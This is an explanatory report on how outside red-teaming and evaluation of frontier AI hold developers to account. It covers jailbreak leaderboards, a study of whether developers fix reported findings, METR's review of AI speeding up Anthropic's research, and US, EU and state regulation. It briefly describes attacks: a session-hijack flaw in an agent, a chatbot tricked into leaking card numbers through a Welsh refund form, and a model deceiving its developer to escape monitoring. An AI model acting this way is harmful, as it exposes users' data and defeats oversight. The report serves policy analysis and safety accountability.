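Singh and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that the public evaluates systems companies have already built but has little chance to shape those still in development. At DEF CON, for example, developers had decided what to build and organisers had chosen the 21 challenges before the players took part.

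Such events have other benefits. One participant at DEF CON said that many of her peers planned to go back to college and work on generative AI. Participants also bring knowledge that company staff may lack, such as what their own communities find insulting. If a developer uses that knowledge to retrain a filter, the product improves, but the people who supplied the knowledge may never find out.

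Companies rarely told even the paid consultants among the interviewees what they had done about the flaws. One consultant recalled, "It wasn't clear what could be changed or would be changed". Another interviewee made the same complaint about the thumbs-down button that chatbots offer ordinary users, because nobody outside the company knows how a click affects training. The interviews that Singh and colleagues quote took place in 2023, and some developers have since told invited assessors more, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

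One interviewee, who worked on AI safety in industry, wanted companies to publish everything from their red teaming that was safe to publish. Singh and colleagues note a danger in requiring this. A developer that must publish every failure may choose an easier test, much as other organisations have taken vulnerable machines offline to prepare for security tests. Reports from outsiders avoid part of this problem because the developer doesn't design the test.

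An organiser of one public event thought that people don't care about the details of AI design and "just want to be protected". Many probably feel that way, and they shouldn't be expected to attend a hacker conference out of civic duty. But they still need somebody who can question the developer for them. A public exercise would come closer to meeting that need if the developers agreed beforehand to publish a reasoned reply to the main findings by a set date, and named someone who could press them if they failed to reply.

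### Public comparison between companies

Publicity can still have consequences, particularly when it lets people compare companies. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for named developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which contained 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in December 2026. In its test of attempts to get help with chemical weapons, a single attack had a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance of breaking those of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

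Gray Swan also runs public competitions and uses the attacks people invent there in its tests. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people took part and 1,179 broke at least one model. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so a company's reputation could not influence how hard they tried. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

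FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compares companies by what an attack would cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reported that it could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards. Because the standard is built from defences that other developers have, it is harder for a company with a poor result to argue that nobody could have done better.

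Comparisons like these put more pressure on a company than an isolated jailbreak does. Any chatbot can fail once, but a developer should be able to explain why its model fails far more often than its rivals'. The comparison has to be fair, and readers can't fully check whether Gray Swan's is, because it keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The scores also measure only how models behave, so a journalist would still have to ask what the developer knew and why it released the product.

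How much a bad score hurts a developer depends on who reads it. A shop choosing a chatbot cares a lot about whether it leaks card numbers, because a leak would lose the shop customers. It cares much less about whether the same model would help a stranger make a chemical weapon, and may buy a model that would if it is cheaper. Reputational pressure is therefore likely to be weakest where the harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers. A developer with a poor score may still decide that explaining itself is good for business, and if it stays silent, Gray Swan can publish the next score.

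## Do developers act on what outside testers find?

Outside testers can bring a finding to a developer under contract, through a bounty programme or by publishing it, but none of these routes guarantees that the developer will fix anything. To see how often developers do, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler compared published findings with the responses that companies and policymakers had made public. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, came out in November 2026. (The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard.)

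### Counting responses to 179 findings

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports on frontier models, the most advanced ones, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Many test results give a developer no reason to act, so the researchers kept only the 211 adverse findings. To count as adverse, a finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible safety hazard according to developers' own safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Using the companies' own frameworks was sensible because it is hard for the industry to dismiss a hazard that its own policies describe.

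Of the 211 findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of these, the researchers checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86.0%).

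Policymakers did little better. The researchers documented policymakers making some use of 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about a fifth, and taking binding action in only one case.

### Did developers ignore the other 154?

Belfer Center researchers concluded that limited public evidence shows developers consistently responding to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. The data don't support the stronger claim that developers ignore 86% of findings.

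Developers retrain their models and adjust their filters all the time, and they may fix a reported flaw without announcing it. Of the 179 findings, 25 have a documented mitigation. If those mitigations are real, developers acted on at least 14% of the findings. If they also fixed half of the other 154 without announcing it, they acted on 102 findings, or 57%, and if they fixed all of them, the rate is 100%.

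The attribution rule excludes further fixes, because a company may find a flaw itself in the same week that an outsider reports it, or may announce better safeguards without mentioning who broke the old ones. The rule is still reasonable, since without it the researchers would have had to guess from the timing whether outside testing led to a fix. For example, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, but the existence of a second version does not by itself show that METR's comments led to any of the changes.

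Some of the 154 findings without a documented response may not have needed one, for example because the model was about to be retired or the attack was too difficult to use in practice. Even if 50 of them needed no action, 104 of the remaining 129 findings (81%) would still have no documented response. That share would fall to half only if 129 of the 154 needed no action.

A more serious limitation for accountability is that the study counts only mitigations as responses. When OpenAI explained why it had rejected some of its assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss, it gave an account of its conduct, but that explanation would not count. The study therefore measures documented remedies rather than how often developers answer their critics, and some of the 154 findings may have received a good answer.

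The sample also includes only published reports. A tester may report a flaw privately, see it fixed and never write it up, so the study would miss a success. It would also miss a failure if a developer used its contract to keep a bad result from being published. It is not obvious which happens more often. Developers also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared.

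Even the 25 documented responses may slightly overstate how well developers act on findings. When a company announces a new safeguard, somebody still has to check that it works. The Belfer Center researchers want formal mechanisms for this verification and follow-up, drawing on a comparison with industries such as drugs and transport.

### Why a silent fix is a problem

The customer who got a shop's chatbot to reveal a card number by writing her request as a refund form in Welsh reports the flaw and hears nothing. A month later she tries the form again, and the chatbot refuses. The company may have fixed the flaw, but if the trick only worked one time in ten, a single refusal is almost no evidence of a fix. With the flaw still there, she would get five refusals in a row 59% of the time. She would need 29 in a row before that chance fell below 5%, and by then she might have lost her account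 for attacking the chatbot.

A developer can say in one sentence whether it fixed a reported flaw, and nobody else can establish this as easily. This is the main reason the missing record matters, even if most of the unrecorded fixes were made. Without a record, outsiders can't tell a developer that fixed a flaw the same day from one that ignored the report. A regulator doesn't know which company to question, and a shop choosing between two chatbots can't favour the more careful developer. Careful developers get no credit for their fixes, so they have less reason to be careful next time.

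Bovens's definition also obliges the actor to explain its conduct, so a forum can ask what happened without first proving neglect. If a tester has shown that a model poses a significant risk by the developer's own criteria, it is reasonable to ask what the developer did about it, and replying that no one can prove it did nothing is a poor answer.

Developers have some good reasons to say little about their fixes. A detailed description of a fix can help attackers get around it, and a company handling thousands of reports can't write at length about each. But software companies routinely publish short notices that identify the flaw an update repairs and credit whoever reported it. An AI developer could do the same without describing the attack, and could say when a flaw has no complete fix.

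Companies may also see a different purpose for outside tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. On that view, a test succeeds once it has supported or undermined the claim. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on how to report evaluations, sets a higher standard. It says audits can identify risks and make developers more responsive only if the evaluations are rigorous and decision-makers use them.

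### The flaws in ChatGPT Agent

Some outside tests lead to quick repairs. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. The testers found security weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session with the agent. OpenAI said publicly that the centre had found the weaknesses and that OpenAI's engineers had fixed them within one business day.

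This case meets every part of the Belfer Center's definition, including a named source for the finding. But the circumstances strongly favoured a repair. The weakness was at least partly a conventional security problem, so engineers could fix it without retraining a model. Leaving it open would have endangered OpenAI's own customers, and the testers worked for a government with which OpenAI wanted good relations. The repair was still valuable, but it is a poor guide to what a developer will do when a fix is expensive or when the people at risk are not its customers.

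### METR's report on AI research at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR described a problem that no engineer could have patched, after investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, development could become too fast for people to manage. NPR reported that some people in the field fear catastrophic consequences.

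A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees, about 15 of whom it interviewed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

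The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Lorica notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Readers also had to trust much that they could not check because of the redactions METR had accepted.

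In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. By the autumn, Anthropic was giving METR what METR called "unprecedented access" to internal data on Anthropic's research, though the criticism may not have prompted this.

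The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, a comparison described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it omitted the company's view that the gain could plausibly exceed two. A worried reader would most want to know this, and nobody could have discovered it by prompting Claude.

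Journalists and politicians noticed the report. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) set the finding beside Dario Amodei's own appeals to slow down. NPR reported calls for new regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and backed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the rest. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.)

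The most direct challenge came from the British Parliament on November 27, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report and its redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called the findings serious, but she refused to give the committee the unredacted report, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers' work. She accepted that withholding the material made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

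In a letter sent the same day and under the same title, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material. He argued that this was no reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. He is right that showing a document to a few legislators is different from publishing it. Anthropic could answer that every extra reader makes a leak more likely, but it would then have to explain why it can trust METR's staff and not the committee.

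This exchange is unusually close to the debate that Bovens describes. A legislature asked a developer to justify itself, the developer gave reasons, and the legislator disputed them in public. The exchange began because an evaluator had been free to say how much of its evidence was missing. By early December, it had not produced a remedy that Anthropic attributed to METR. White's letter mentions voluntary steps towards five principles that Amodei had proposed for AI laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. She wrote that these steps had begun "in recent months" and did not present any of them as a response to the report. In the ChatGPT Agent case, OpenAI had announced a repair within a day, which left little to debate.

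### Promises to act on test results

Developers can avoid arguing over each finding by saying in advance how they will respond, which is how safety frameworks are supposed to work. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal as a pair of thresholds. The developer chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a measure of how well its safeguards work. If the danger score passes its threshold, the safeguards must reach theirs, and if they can't, the developer stops development or release until they can. An outsider with the test results could then check whether the developer had kept its commitment.

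Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not specify who made the final decision. Thresholds used words like "severe" without defining how to measure severity. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red teaming. If a tester discovers a danger that nobody had listed, the framework may contain no commitment that covers it.

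Charnock and colleagues quote similar wording about outside testing itself. Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", so either company could keep its promise without commissioning any outside tests.

Low scores from Stelling and colleagues partly reflect the industry's youth, since aviation had decades to develop its standards. Some vagueness is also sensible when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. But they calculated that a company that adopted the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 51%. The gap between the best existing practices and the median company was largest for governance, at 75% versus 20%. Companies can name an executive responsible for risk or involve internal auditors without any new science, yet seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

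These scores measure what companies had written down, and a company might behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers conduct. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026 across 37 indicators. Seven independent experts graded each company, and the institute averaged their grades.

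| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The experts could weight the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so the difference between a C and a C+ is weak evidence. The specific criticisms are more useful. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it used external testers widely, but its leaders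 could overrule its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises on such risks.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. There is a real argument for this condition, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a tester can establish only what one company's model does, so under such a pledge even an undisputed finding is not enough to determine whether the company has to act.

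Stelling and colleagues noticed earlier cases in which companies had weakened their commitments, and objected that the companies often gave no clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't tell whether a company has learned something or has moved a threshold because its next model was about to cross it. The disagreement between METR and Anthropic over the early warning threshold was similar, although the wording hadn't changed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, she said that on her reading Anthropic had already passed the point its framework calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had the final say on what its own threshold meant, and neither she nor METR could make it accept their reading.

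## What can governments require when a test finds a risk?

A government can take the final say away from a developer, but it usually needs a law to do so, and the law may give it some powers and not others. Suppose a red team finds that an unreleased model gives amateurs real help towards making a biological weapon. Five powers could affect what happens next:

1. Requiring testing. Without this power, the developer might never have hired the red team.
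2. Requiring reporting. The developer has to tell an authority or the public what the team found.
3. Demanding answers. The authority can ask about things the developer left out, such as why managers kept to the release date, and can insist on seeing the records or the model.
4. Ordering a remedy. The developer has to add a safeguard, or keep the model off the market until it does.
5. Imposing a sanction. The authority can fine the developer for breaking the rules, or ask a court to.

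In Bovens's terms, a reporting duty informs the forum, the power to demand answers allows debate, and remedies and sanctions are consequences. Governments have agreed most easily on reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

The table compares the main regimes as they stood in December 2026. The last row covers an accord that six companies signed with the White House in September.

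| Regime | Testing | Reporting | Answers | Remedy | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents; test documentation on request | Commission can demand documents and access to the model | Commission can require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; Commission's powers since August 2026 |
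| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Framework, release reports, safety incidents | No dedicated power | None | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Framework, disclosures, safety incidents | State financial regulator can write rules | Depends on those rules | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
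| Illinois SB 315 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises, plus an annual audit | Framework, release reports, safety incidents, risks from internal use | Auditor sees unredacted records; the state gets a redacted report | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Starts January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| US government testing | By agreement | By agreement | None | None | None | Voluntary |
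| UK government testing | By agreement | By agreement | None | None | None | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Companies promise to hire an auditor | No deadline for publishing results | Board committees aim to review compliance | None | None | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only regime in the table with all five powers. It applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also assess and mitigate the risks, so a developer that red-teamed a model thoroughly and then ignored the results would be breaking the law.

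The duty to report is narrower: developers must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, about serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it led to harm such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The weapons finding would not qualify, because the red team found the problem before it caused harm. The AI Office can still ask for the developer's technical documentation, which must describe its adversarial testing.

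The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) fills in some of the detail of the EU AI Act's requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can rely on the chapter to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't follow the code or a European standard have to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, which it then assesses.

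Signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable while so few organisations do this work, but a developer could qualify for it by offering evaluators unattractive terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had accepted.

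Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the European Commission can request documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to mitigate it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls all of these "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

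Before asking for such a measure, the Commission can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. The developer could then no longer withdraw the commitment when a competitor released something faster, which would help with the broken and weakened promises that critics of safety frameworks complain about.

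Outsiders have some ways to start this process. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the rules. The shop whose chatbot leaked card numbers might do this if its supplier had built the chatbot on a covered model. If a panel of independent scientists suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can also send the AI Office a formal alert. A researcher with a serious finding can't issue an alert herself, but she can try to convince the panel to issue one.

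Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to investigate and fine began on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how readily the Commission will use these powers. A developer facing a recall would probably go to court, but the Commission can compel it to respond, which no private evaluator can do.

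### Three American states

US state laws rely much more on what developers write about themselves. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois followed its general approach. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" such frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

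A binding framework is better than a voluntary promise because a company that announces a safety threshold and ignores it can now face a penalty, at least in California. But the developer still writes the framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards and uses third parties to assess risk. It doesn't specify any test or set a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

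A developer can also change its framework. In Illinois, it will have to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. This addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that companies weakened their commitments without explaining why. However, a company could still raise a threshold and release the model before publishing its justification.

The Illinois law would eventually require the developer to make the weapons finding public. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. But it can wait until the moment of release to publish them, which is too late for readers to object. For models it uses internally, it must send the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

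Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California allows 15 days in ordinary cases. Most of the incidents on the Illinois list involve actual harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even without harm, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to produce it. There is a good reason for this exclusion, since a company that had to file an emergency report after every successful test might stop running difficult ones. But it also means that when a red team catches a model deceiving its developer in such a test, the developer doesn't have to report it within 72 hours.

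These laws also leave out most of the flaws that testers find. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that leaks card numbers falls far below this threshold, so the customer who found the flaw would have to rely on data-protection or consumer law.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's cap is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for one with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%. A lawsuit by a state attorney general is also embarrassing and expensive, and several violations could add up, but the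 fine alone would not deter a company that stood to earn hundreds of millions from an early release.

New York may go further than other states. Its amended law gives the state's Department of Financial Services authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department is used to supervising banks and might ask for much more than a published document. In Illinois, each large developer must name a person to receive the state's inquiries, but the law doesn't say that the company has to answer them. The state can also get information by specifying what goes into an annual disclosure statement, though this is slower.

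### Auditing a company against its own framework

From January 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that the annual audit has no equivalent in California or New York, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

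The auditor has stronger rights than many invited evaluators. The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the results. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no notes away, but it has no right to approve the conclusions.

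Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards if amateurs using the model complete at least 50% of a set of weapons-related test tasks. The developer reports a score of 45% and releases the model without the safeguards. The auditor can check whether the score was 45%, whether the testers used the promised method and whether the right people reviewed the result. If managers dropped two embarrassing test runs, the auditor may find them in the records. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. These checks examine how the developer operates, which testers can't learn by prompting the model.

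The audit covers only compliance with the law's requirements and the company's own framework. The auditor has no mandate to say that 50% was a reckless threshold, or that the test tasks were too easy to measure danger fairly. If a red team discovers a risk that isn't in the framework, the company could release a dangerous model and still be in full compliance. And if the framework says only that the company "may consider" a pause, as many did when Stelling and colleagues scored them, almost nothing the company does would count as a deviation.

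Letting auditors overrule a company's threshold would also cause problems. Experts disagree on where thresholds belong, so auditors would be making policy, and different auditors would make different policies. It is reasonable to want an elected government to set the standard and auditors to apply it, but Illinois has created the auditors without setting the standard.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask for access to the report also receive it "with redactions". The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, but the officials deciding whether to sue may still not see all the evidence the auditor read.

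The company also chooses the auditor, and nothing in the Illinois law stops it from choosing a more lenient one the following year. But only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and a court would then decide whether the company had followed its framework. Anthropic's interpretation prevailed in the dispute over whether it had crossed its own warning threshold, whereas a court applying the Illinois law would not have to accept the company's interpretation.

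### Protection for employees who speak up

A regulator with few powers to question developers depends on employees who know what it should ask about. California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, and they can sue if their employer retaliates.

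The Illinois General Assembly adopted similar rules. A large developer must have an internal channel through which employees can anonymously report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. It must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done. A tester whose managers released a model despite her finding would therefore get some explanation, but only if she had reported one of these two things. Directors and officers must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, except for allegations against themselves.

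Employees may safely talk to only a short list of people, which doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. These provisions would not clearly protect an employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. The Illinois provisions also don't cover people who aren't employees, such as contracted red-teamers and visiting assessors, although other whistleblower laws may help some of them. These gaps matter because so much testing now depends on conversations between safety staff and outsiders.

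### Government testers in the US and the UK

Governments also have their own evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way, and when the British government set it up in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. These agreements are voluntary, so neither body can compel a developer to provide a model or fix a flaw. When CAISI found the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI voluntarily fixed them within a business day.

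Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, set up a more elaborate system that is also voluntary. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. They would use it to decide which models are "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

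Government testers' month with an unreleased model is longer than METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, and they can use classified knowledge about real attackers. But if they find something alarming, the executive order gives them no power to block the model's release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements.

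In practice, the government has more influence than the order suggests. It shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies have good reasons to cooperate, because the government buys their products and controls their exports.

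Informal pressure can get a dangerous model withdrawn quickly, but it is a poor substitute for a published rule. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. A developer can't easily challenge a decision based on a rule it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether the government treated one company more gently than another. Some secrecy about tests for hacking is unavoidable, but the government could still publish who makes the decision and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

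### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The accord's four voluntary commitments emphasise internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called the accord a continuation of self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

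The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published some after its AI task force had met the companies. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed that by December 31 it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

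These deadlines are more useful than the original pledge, because anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor. The auditors should also start a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit, publishing the findings or fixing any problems. A company could hire a firm on December 31, give it a narrow assignment and still meet its commitment.

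The accord's board committees could become real forums for accountability if they see the auditors' full findings and can delay a release. They would be accountable to shareholders more than to the public, and the government has reserved no penalty for companies that miss the accord's deadlines. "Morally binding" commitments may have some effect on companies that made them beside the president and would not want to explain a failure to him, but that pressure would depend on how much the president cared about the subject at the time.

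Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about such arrangements. The groups welcomed the companies' voluntary steps towards transparency but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups wanted mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

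### Three proposals in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the state laws, the bills would therefore let the government order a remedy.

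*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original FRONTIER Act in July. That version, led by Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The new version contains no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator could block the bio-weapons model in the example but would have no fixed standard to cite. This gives the regulator flexibility, but it may also invite lawsuits from developers who say they could not have known what was expected.

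Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under licensing, a developer has to satisfy officials before release, whereas a power to block releases requires officials to notice a danger and build a case in time. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to show that it had dealt with its red team's findings. However, safe models would also have to wait for approval, and an understaffed regulator could delay them for months.

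Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and models would have to meet government standards. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Government evaluators wouldn't risk losing a client, but the government would have to compete for staff with the AI companies, which could pay far more.

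SAFE would also let CAISI limit how quickly models' capabilities grow and set how much human oversight developers must maintain. CAISI could then respond to a finding like METR's about the pace of Anthropic's research by ordering the company to slow down or keep more people involved. It would need good measurements to do this fairly, but METR's estimates varied widely.

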